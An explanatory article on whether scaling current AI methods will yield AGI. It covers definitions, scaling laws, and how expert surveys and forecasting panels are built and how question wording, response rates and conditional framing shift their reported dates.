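# Will scaling alone produce AGI? What expert surveys and prediction markets say, and how the disagreement has moved

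## What is being forecast, and what does "scaling alone" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and whether companies can build it by making today's systems larger or will first need a new idea. People have tried to measure these opinions with surveys, expert panels, forecasting sites and betting markets.

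Doubts about scaling and forecasts of when AGI will arrive are answers to different questions, often from different people, so both can be right. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its research community, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Yet every group of forecasters covered in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* had brought its dates forward in recent years, though one of them, the forecasting site Metaculus, later moved back a little.

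### What counts as AGI

Forecasts of AGI use quite different definitions. The research group AI Impacts, which surveys authors at leading AI conferences, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) repeats this definition. The same surveys ask separately about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

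The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a narrower and more exact definition. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The definition excludes physical jobs such as plumbing and surgery. By contrast, the best-known AGI question on Metaculus includes general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours considers that too strict because robotics lags behind, but it also considers the question too lax because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

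Other definitions start from a single person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the test batteries psychologists use on people. That is a much lower bar than beating a top-decile professional in every desk occupation, which no person could do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it can already do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares several such definitions and rejects them as inconsistent, arguing partly that human cognition isn't general either.

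Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, uses a loose definition of AGI and has said that it already exists. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his test is an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Because definitions vary, two people with identical expectations about the technology can give dates decades apart, so a date is nearly useless without its definition.

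### Language models and scaling

Most arguments about how to reach AGI are about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths ("weights" or "parameters") can change. Developers show the network a stretch of text and have it predict what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The network picks up whatever patterns help it predict, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody programmed in.

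That first stage is pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. A second stage, post-training, refines the result. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs, as can automatic checks in mathematics and programming. More recently, developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, so that they use more computing power when answering hard questions.

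Scaling originally meant pre-training models with more computing power ("compute"), data and parameters. Larger networks can learn finer patterns, and more text contains more patterns to learn. Because the text touches on most of what people do, the model improves at many kinds of tasks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that more pre-training makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly.

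The improvement also follows a regular curve. Researchers track a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text, and over a wide range the loss has fallen as a power of the compute:

loss ≈ a × compute^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. The next tenfold increase takes another 11% off what remains. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and buys slightly less, which sounds like a poor bargain, but a company can estimate the gain before it spends the money. Sutskever's explanation for why companies took to scaling is that it was a low-risk way to invest. Telling researchers to go away and think of something offers no such assurance.

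Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, points out in R&D World that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, rather than properties of the universe, so they can stop holding. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, however, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. Even if the curve holds, it predicts loss, not whether a model can run a legal case or a laboratory. Someone who expects scaling to produce AGI is betting both that the curve will hold and that better prediction will keep producing the skills that models still lack.

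### Two senses of scaling, and what a new paradigm would be

The term "scaling" now covers more than it used to. Until recently, most progress came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. In a November 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutskever said companies were moving from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning, and wondered whether "scaling" was the right name for what might simply be a more productive way of using computers.

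"Scaling" has two senses. In the narrow sense, it is more compute, more data and larger models, with the training method unchanged. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*, had something like this in mind when he said the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued. In the broad sense, scaling also includes steady improvement of today's family of methods, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Narrow scaling could plateau while broad scaling still brings fast progress, so a researcher can consistently answer no to "will scaling get us there?" in the narrow sense and yes in the broad one. Reports of a survey can also change which methods the question covered. AAAI asked about "current AI approaches", but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level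 intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as large language models.

A new paradigm is a change in architecture or learning method as large as the transformer or deep learning itself. Astral Codex Ten's May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates modern deep learning to about 2010 and the transformer to 2017.

Deep learning trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, so a system learns directly from examples rather than from rules written by people. Transformer recounts that researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Those rules left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words.

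The transformer was a new architecture within deep learning. The networks that dominated language work before it, LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), read a text in order and carried forward a running summary. A transformer compares the words in a passage with one another all at once, which lets many chips share the work of training. The new idea was therefore part of what made scaling effective, rather than an alternative to it.

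Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same comparison when he bet that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took the remark as a retreat. It doesn't have to be one, because a person can expect a better architecture without thinking AGI requires it.

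The line between broad scaling and a new paradigm is blurry, and no survey has defined it precisely. AI Impacts defined "current methods" as known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", and admitted that this was not precise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning (a model that keeps learning after its release), better memory and better long-term planning. Even if he is right, that doesn't answer the survey question, because a breakthrough could fall on either side of the line. If continual learning arrives as one more stage of training on a transformer, most people would count it as broad scaling, but if it requires a different kind of network, it is a new paradigm.

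### Three questions that look like one

When AGI will arrive is a separate question from whether scaling will be enough to produce it. If scaling isn't enough, the arrival date also depends on how soon somebody finds what is missing. People often answer the question about scaling and believe they have also answered the one about timing.

A forecaster can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect AGI fairly soon. Ines, an invented forecaster, gives scaling, even in the broad sense, only a one-in-five chance of being enough. She suspects that the missing piece is a way for models to learn from experience as efficiently as people do. But she knows that several well-funded groups are looking for it, and she expects the data centers to be ready when one of them succeeds, so she gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2036.

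Sutskever's view is close to Ines's. He told Patel that the current approach would go some distance and "then peter out", because models generalise far worse than people do. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human, he said 5 to 20 years.

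Someone might also be sure that scaling suffices and still expect a long wait, because the necessary training runs need more chips and power stations than anyone can build in a decade. But "AGI is far off" does not follow from "language models will never be AGI". Astral Codex Ten accepts the premise for the sake of argument and objects that the conclusion also needs an estimate of how long the new idea will take. A forecast date for AGI combines both routes, each weighted by its probability, so a doubter's date depends heavily on the answer to the third question.

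### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year AGI arrives. Forecasters rarely believe in a single year. The easiest way to write a timeline down is cumulatively, as the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. Here is Ines's timeline.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
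| 2100 | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. Her median is 2036, the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Her quartiles, the years by which she gives it a 25% and a 75% chance, are 2030 and 2050, so her interquartile range is 20 years. The median is six years after the first quartile and fourteen years before the third. Timelines often have this lopsided shape because AGI can't arrive in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely. An average year can't be calculated for her forecast because "never" has no date.

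A journalist could accurately report that Ines expects AGI by 2036, that she sees a one-in-four chance by 2030, or that she thinks it may well take until after 2050. Someone planning for risk may care more about the 2030 figure than about her median of 2036.

"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group. Suppose five forecasters have personal medians of 2029, 2032, 2036, 2060 and 2100. The group's median is 2036 and the average is about 2051. If the most sceptical forecaster moves from 2100 to 2300, the average rises by 40 years but the median doesn't change, which is why surveys usually report the median. But the group's median doesn't show how unsure each person is, so five people who are each nearly certain of their own year can produce the same median as five who are all as unsure as Ines.

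### Where the numbers come from

In a one-off survey, such as AAAI's, a large group of researchers answers questions. Organisers can repeat the survey in a later year, as AI Impacts has done, but mostly different people answer, so a change in the results may partly reflect who replied.

A repeated panel surveys the same people more than once, so a new answer to an old question shows that a panelist has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

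Forecasting platforms and prediction markets are open to anyone at any time. A platform such as Metaculus pools its users' probability estimates and scores them for accuracy once the outcome is known. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays one dollar and sells for 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%.

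## When do surveyed experts expect human-level AI?

Researchers in AI Impacts' October 2023 survey gave a combined 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, researchers answering the same question had given 2060. In spring 2026, experts on the LEAP panel gave 2050 for AGI, under a different definition. These dates depend partly on whom the organisers invited, who replied and how the analysts combined the answers.

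### Polls before 2016

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. According to Michie's graph, as reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), 17% answered 20 years, 19% answered 50 and 25% answered more than 50. The audience at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College was more pessimistic. Of the 123 who voted, 41% thought it would take more than 50 years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought machines never would.

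Two small polls at specialist conferences produced earlier dates. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave 2040 as the year by which a machine would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, which requires it to convince people in conversation that it is human. They gave 2045 for an even chance of a machine doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2011, 35 people at another conference gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

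Müller and Bostrom then ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and the median respondent put the chance of HLMI at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

One group strongly influenced the 2040 date. People who had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave a median of 2040. The median was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The AGI group also had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 10% for the Greek researchers. Averaging the four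 groups' medians, which gives each group equal weight, moves the date to 2047.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and let people choose several. About 40% chose artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware, 36% large datasets and 33% some method that was still completely unknown. People's choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave for HLMI, so those who chose an unknown method did not give noticeably later dates than anyone else.

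### The first AI Impacts survey

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several co-authors began the series now known as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). They wrote to every researcher who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, so the people they contacted were not chosen for their interest in AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied.

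"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" kept the term HLMI but changed the requirement from most professions to every task. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061. A harder target should come later, other things being equal, so the stricter definition probably explains part of the gap between this survey and Müller and Bostrom's.

In 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, put an almost identical question to a wider group of specialists and got similar answers. The median was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts.

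### How three answers become a date

Each respondent to these surveys gives only three points on a timeline. Half estimate how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, a format that produces later dates. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight.

To combine the answers, the analysts first fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero, rise and level off at 100%:

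F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the chance of HLMI within t years. The parameter k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The fit uses the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 survey data, reports median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years to the three questions. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years closely fits a researcher who gave those three answers, with a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 88% within 50.

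A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, though, so it can't match every set of three answers. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, when the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. Using more flexible curves that pass through all three points changed the combined forecast very little. A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come. When people wrote "never" in 2023, the analysts entered 100 million years.

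The second step is to average the heights of all the curves for each year. Suppose three researchers' curves are at 95%, 45% and 10% in 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date, even though none of the three curves is at 50% that year. An ESPAI date is therefore a different measure from the group median described earlier, which is the middle person's date.

Adamczewski combined the respondents' probability curves using their median height instead of the average. The same analysis merged the HLMI question with the one about automating every occupation, which drew far later answers. The combined forecast gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better than the average, so 2073 is better read as a sign of how much the choice of method matters than as a correction. The analysis is more useful for showing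 how much the respondents disagreed, which a single date hides. A quarter of their curves gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### From 2061 to 2047

The forecast date for human-level AI barely changed in the six years after the first survey. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and they reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Of the 524 who replied, 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060.

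Their definition was easier to meet. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but they did not have to be cheaper. AI Impacts, in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), says this rewording makes the results harder to compare. If researchers had kept the same expectations and read the definition closely, their forecast date should have been earlier than the one in the 2016 survey. Either they had grown a little more cautious or the exact definition made little difference to their answers.

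Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition, and could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. In a little over three years, the combined forecast of these 49 for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. Those who replied were also a skewed group, since 14% of them had taken their first degrees in Asia, against 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers with Asian degrees tend to give earlier dates.

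AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both surveys.

| ESPAI survey | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

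The reply counts are totals for each survey. Not everyone answers every question, because AI Impacts assigns many questions at random to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. AI Impacts told them to consider whether HLMI would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It also told them to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

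The 13-year drop happened over about 14 months, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that time. AI Impacts also added authors from three more conferences and a journal to the 2023 survey, but this doesn't seem to explain the drop. Researchers who had published at the two original conferences made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, and their opinions were very similar to the full sample's. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among people who had answered in the same question format, and found it far too large to be due to chance.

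Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than those for human-level AI. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Forecasts for these moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Of the tasks that the 2016 survey also covered, researchers expected most to take longer than they had forecast then. The smaller change in the task forecasts is a little odd if researchers based one set of forecasts on the other.

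AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in an October *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts still listed none on its blog at the start of January 2026. The latest published HLMI forecast in the series therefore comes from people who answered in October 2023, before developers made most of their recent gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

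### The LEAP panel in 2026

More recent expert forecasts come from LEAP, a monthly panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who come from industry, academia and policy.

LEAP surveys a different group of experts from AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or think-tank staff. That may be an advantage for questions about how AI will affect jobs or energy use, but an "expert" in a LEAP headline is often not someone who builds AI.

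The panel forecast when AGI would arrive in its eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute's detailed definition of AGI is roughly an affordable commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

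It is not entirely clear which definition of AGI the panelists used for those dates. In a footnote to the same post, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person alive is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out a few occupations, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. Panelists more likely used the detailed definition in the main text, but the post doesn't explain the discrepancy.

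LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are close, but they are dates for different targets. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI must do everything better and for less money than people. LEAP's experts had also seen two and a half more years of progress. Their later date for an easier target suggests that they are considerably more cautious than the conference authors, but the two surveys also combine answers differently, so the size of that gap is unknown.

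### Which experts to ask

People who seek out the subject of human-level AI tend to expect it sooner. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, two on AI research in general (ICML and IJCAI) and one on human-level AI. Across all three, the median forecast was a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it could automate 99%. Those at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and were more certain of them.

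The forecasts of people who volunteer to predict AI progress can differ even more from those of the conference authors. In an open survey on how AI would progress during 2025, the median forecast for HLMI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* divides the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The combined ESPAI forecast from 2023 put the chance of HLMI by 2031 at only 20%.

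The early dates may partly reflect who was surveyed, since people who already believe that AGI is close have more reason to attend a conference about it. But people who study the question closely may also come to believe that AGI is close because the evidence points that way, and a survey of dates can't separate the two explanations. Surveying every author at a conference avoids this selection problem, but most of those authors have given the subject little thought. In 2023, only 7.6% of ESPAI respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

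In the 2016 survey, a researcher's citation count and career length didn't predict their HLMI date, but where they took their first degree did. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave a combined date 30 years away, against 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. The difference was smaller in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that respondents with Asian degrees expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If a conference accepts more papers from this group, a survey of its authors will therefore give an earlier date even if nobody changes their mind.

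### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part. A low response rate does no harm by itself, since a small random sample of a population can represent it well. The trouble comes if those who stay away think differently, and the error then depends on both numbers:

error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

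Suppose the respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the non-respondents would have given it 40%. With a response rate of 15%, the survey overstates the average by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. The 2023 curve rises 30 points between 2031 and 2047, then takes 63 years to rise the next 30. Depending on how steep the curve is just after 2047, an error of 8.5 points would move the 50% date by 5 to 18 years. So a modest difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents could shift the date by as much as the drop from 2060 to 2047.

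Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have suspected that respondents differ from non-respondents, mainly because people who worry about AI are more willing to answer. Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results suggest a rate of only about 10% when the organisers invite more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which used similar recruiting methods, had a 4% response rate.

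AI Impacts also tried to recruit people with no special interest in the subject. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, the organisers offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered the money to everyone. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022, which is a small reason for caution when comparing the two years.

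Another check compares people who replied with those who didn't, using public information. In 2016, the two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that those who replied had somewhat weaker publication records and were more likely to work at universities than in industry. In 2023, women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general, but only about a tenth of those researchers were women, which limits the possible error.

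Researchers with first degrees in Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to take part. Since they expect HLMI sooner, correcting for their underrepresentation would make the survey's date slightly earlier. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to answer, but notes that they are few. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and not all of those would be safety researchers.

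Grace's best check is to exclude respondents with more than a slight interest in those impacts. Doing so doesn't change the answers about the risk of human extinction, which is what most of the critics had in mind, but the *FAQ* has no similar test for the HLMI date. Comparing citations and degrees also can't show whether, among researchers with the same record, those who expected HLMI later were less likely to answer the survey.

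## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Seemingly minor changes in wording have moved expert forecasts by decades. The largest such effect on AI timelines is in AI Impacts' survey, ESPAI. In 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

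### Every task or every occupation

HLMI covers tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers occupations. The definitions otherwise match. Both require unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, and for both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

In all three surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was more than 60 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). FAOL shouldn't come later, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues likewise write that reaching HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already arrived or is close.

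| ESPAI survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is already there in the original 2023 responses, which Adamczewski lists, so it doesn't come from the way the analysts combined the answers. Respondents asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. Those asked when the chance would reach 50% put it 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations.

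The exact FAOL date shifts easily, though. Adamczewski looked at the chance that each respondent's curve gave FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large group near zero and another near 100%. The average of the two groups rises slowly and crosses 50% in a year that few people in either group would choose. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the FAOL curve takes about 60 years to rise from 20% to 50%. At that rate, a ten-point change in the average probability moves the date by about 20 years, which may be why the FAOL date has changed so much more between surveys than the HLMI date.

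The two questions also had different lead-ins. HLMI respondents first read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, but FAOL respondents did not. They first forecast when machines could take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and forecast that too, before answering the question about all occupations. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has read the words "every task" and pictured typical tasks. The missing assumption about science should also push the FAOL date later, but it seems very unlikely to account for the full 69-year gap.

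That is a guess, because the survey didn't vary these differences one at a time. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They also say respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest.

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same rate, the median projection reaches human level in 19 years, which is closer to the direct forecast for HLMI (24 years) than to the one for FAOL (93 years). This supports the earlier date only weakly, because each researcher was judging a single area and the slowest areas will take longer than the median one.

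People who cite a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. In its write-up of the 2022 survey, AI Impacts had already warned that it expected its HLMI date to be earlier than an overall estimate that included FAOL. "Experts expect human-level AI by 2047" accurately reports the answer to one question, but it leaves out that a nearly identical question in the same survey got 2116.

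### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts asks some ESPAI respondents how many years it will take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and asks others how probable HLMI is within a given number of years. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. If AI Impacts had used only one format, its headline date would have been about 2040 with the first or about 2057 with the second.

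Omar, an invented AI researcher, shows why this shouldn't happen. In October 2023 he gets the version with fixed probabilities. He answers that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers to those three questions. The gamma curve that fits his answers (k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, described earlier) also gives his chance for any other number of years. So if Omar had received the other version and had been consistent, his answers would have been close to those in the middle column below. The right-hand column gives the median answers from the people who received that version.

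| HLMI within | Omar, if consistent | Median answer from people given years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should hold much the same opinions on average, and the difference in their answers comes from the form of the question. People who are very unsure may write down whatever looks moderate, such as "20 years" when asked for a number of years or "30%" when asked for a probability.

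The effect extends beyond HLMI. Among respondents given years, the median estimate of the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 was 50%. Among those given probabilities, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner. Grace and colleagues had found the same effect in 2016, in all their forecasting questions and in their pilot studies. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people given fixed probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than those given fixed years. When they analysed the format together with respondents' backgrounds, only the format significantly predicted the date.

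Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts. Psychologists had documented the difference before the AI surveys began, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in that research, so they averaged the two. Averaging is reasonable, but it makes 2047 a compromise between two groups who gave quite different answers.

Question format also affects comparisons with older polls. According to Grace and colleagues, the HLMI surveys shortly before theirs had used fixed probabilities, which produce earlier dates. Half of the 2016 respondents got fixed years instead, which was bound to make the combined date later than if everyone had got fixed probabilities. So some of the gap between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and ESPAI's 2061 probably comes from the format, in addition to the stricter definition.

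Adamczewski notes that a purist could take all this to mean that expert opinion on the date is "undefined or unstable", rather than that experts disagree. The purist has a point, because a researcher who would answer 2040 or 2057 depending on the form of the question doesn't have a settled view that a better survey could uncover.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

The LEAP panel's 2050 date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median year if that happens. Together, these figures imply a less than 50% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result calls 2050 the median forecast and omits the condition, so it is easy to misread as a 50% chance by that year.

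To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply the two parts:

chance by year t = chance it happens before 2100 × chance by year t if it does

For 2050 that is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. The same calculation works for the experts' quartiles.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

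If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, the overall chance of AGI by a given year reaches 50% when the conditional chance, which assumes AGI arrives before 2100, reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the conditional median. A lower chance of AGI would widen the gap, and a forecaster who gives AGI less than a 50% chance before 2100 has no unconditional median this century, however early their conditional median is.

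Even 2057 is only approximate, because the product of two medians may not equal the median of the products. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 50%, an 80% and a 100% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give it a 50%, a 20% and an 80% chance of coming by 2050. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. But the panelists' overall chances for 2050 are 25%, 16% and 80%, with a median of 25%. The right method is to multiply each panelist's two answers and then take the median, which requires the individual responses.

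ESPAI's 2047 is more comparable to LEAP's 2057 than to LEAP's 2050, because it doesn't depend on HLMI arriving this century, and the curves behind it allow for much later dates. The gap between the conference authors and the panel is therefore nearer ten years than three, even though the panel had the easier target. Some of that gap might arise because ESPAI's respondents assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt science, whereas a LEAP panelist who fears a major war could lower the 80% to allow for it.

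### Forecasting what a panel will say

No outside fact can settle whether a given system counts as AGI, so the institute asks panelists to forecast what the panel itself will later say. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. Answers to this question are given as probabilities and dates, but on another LEAP question the institute asked for something other than a probability and reported it as one, which led to a dispute in November 2025.

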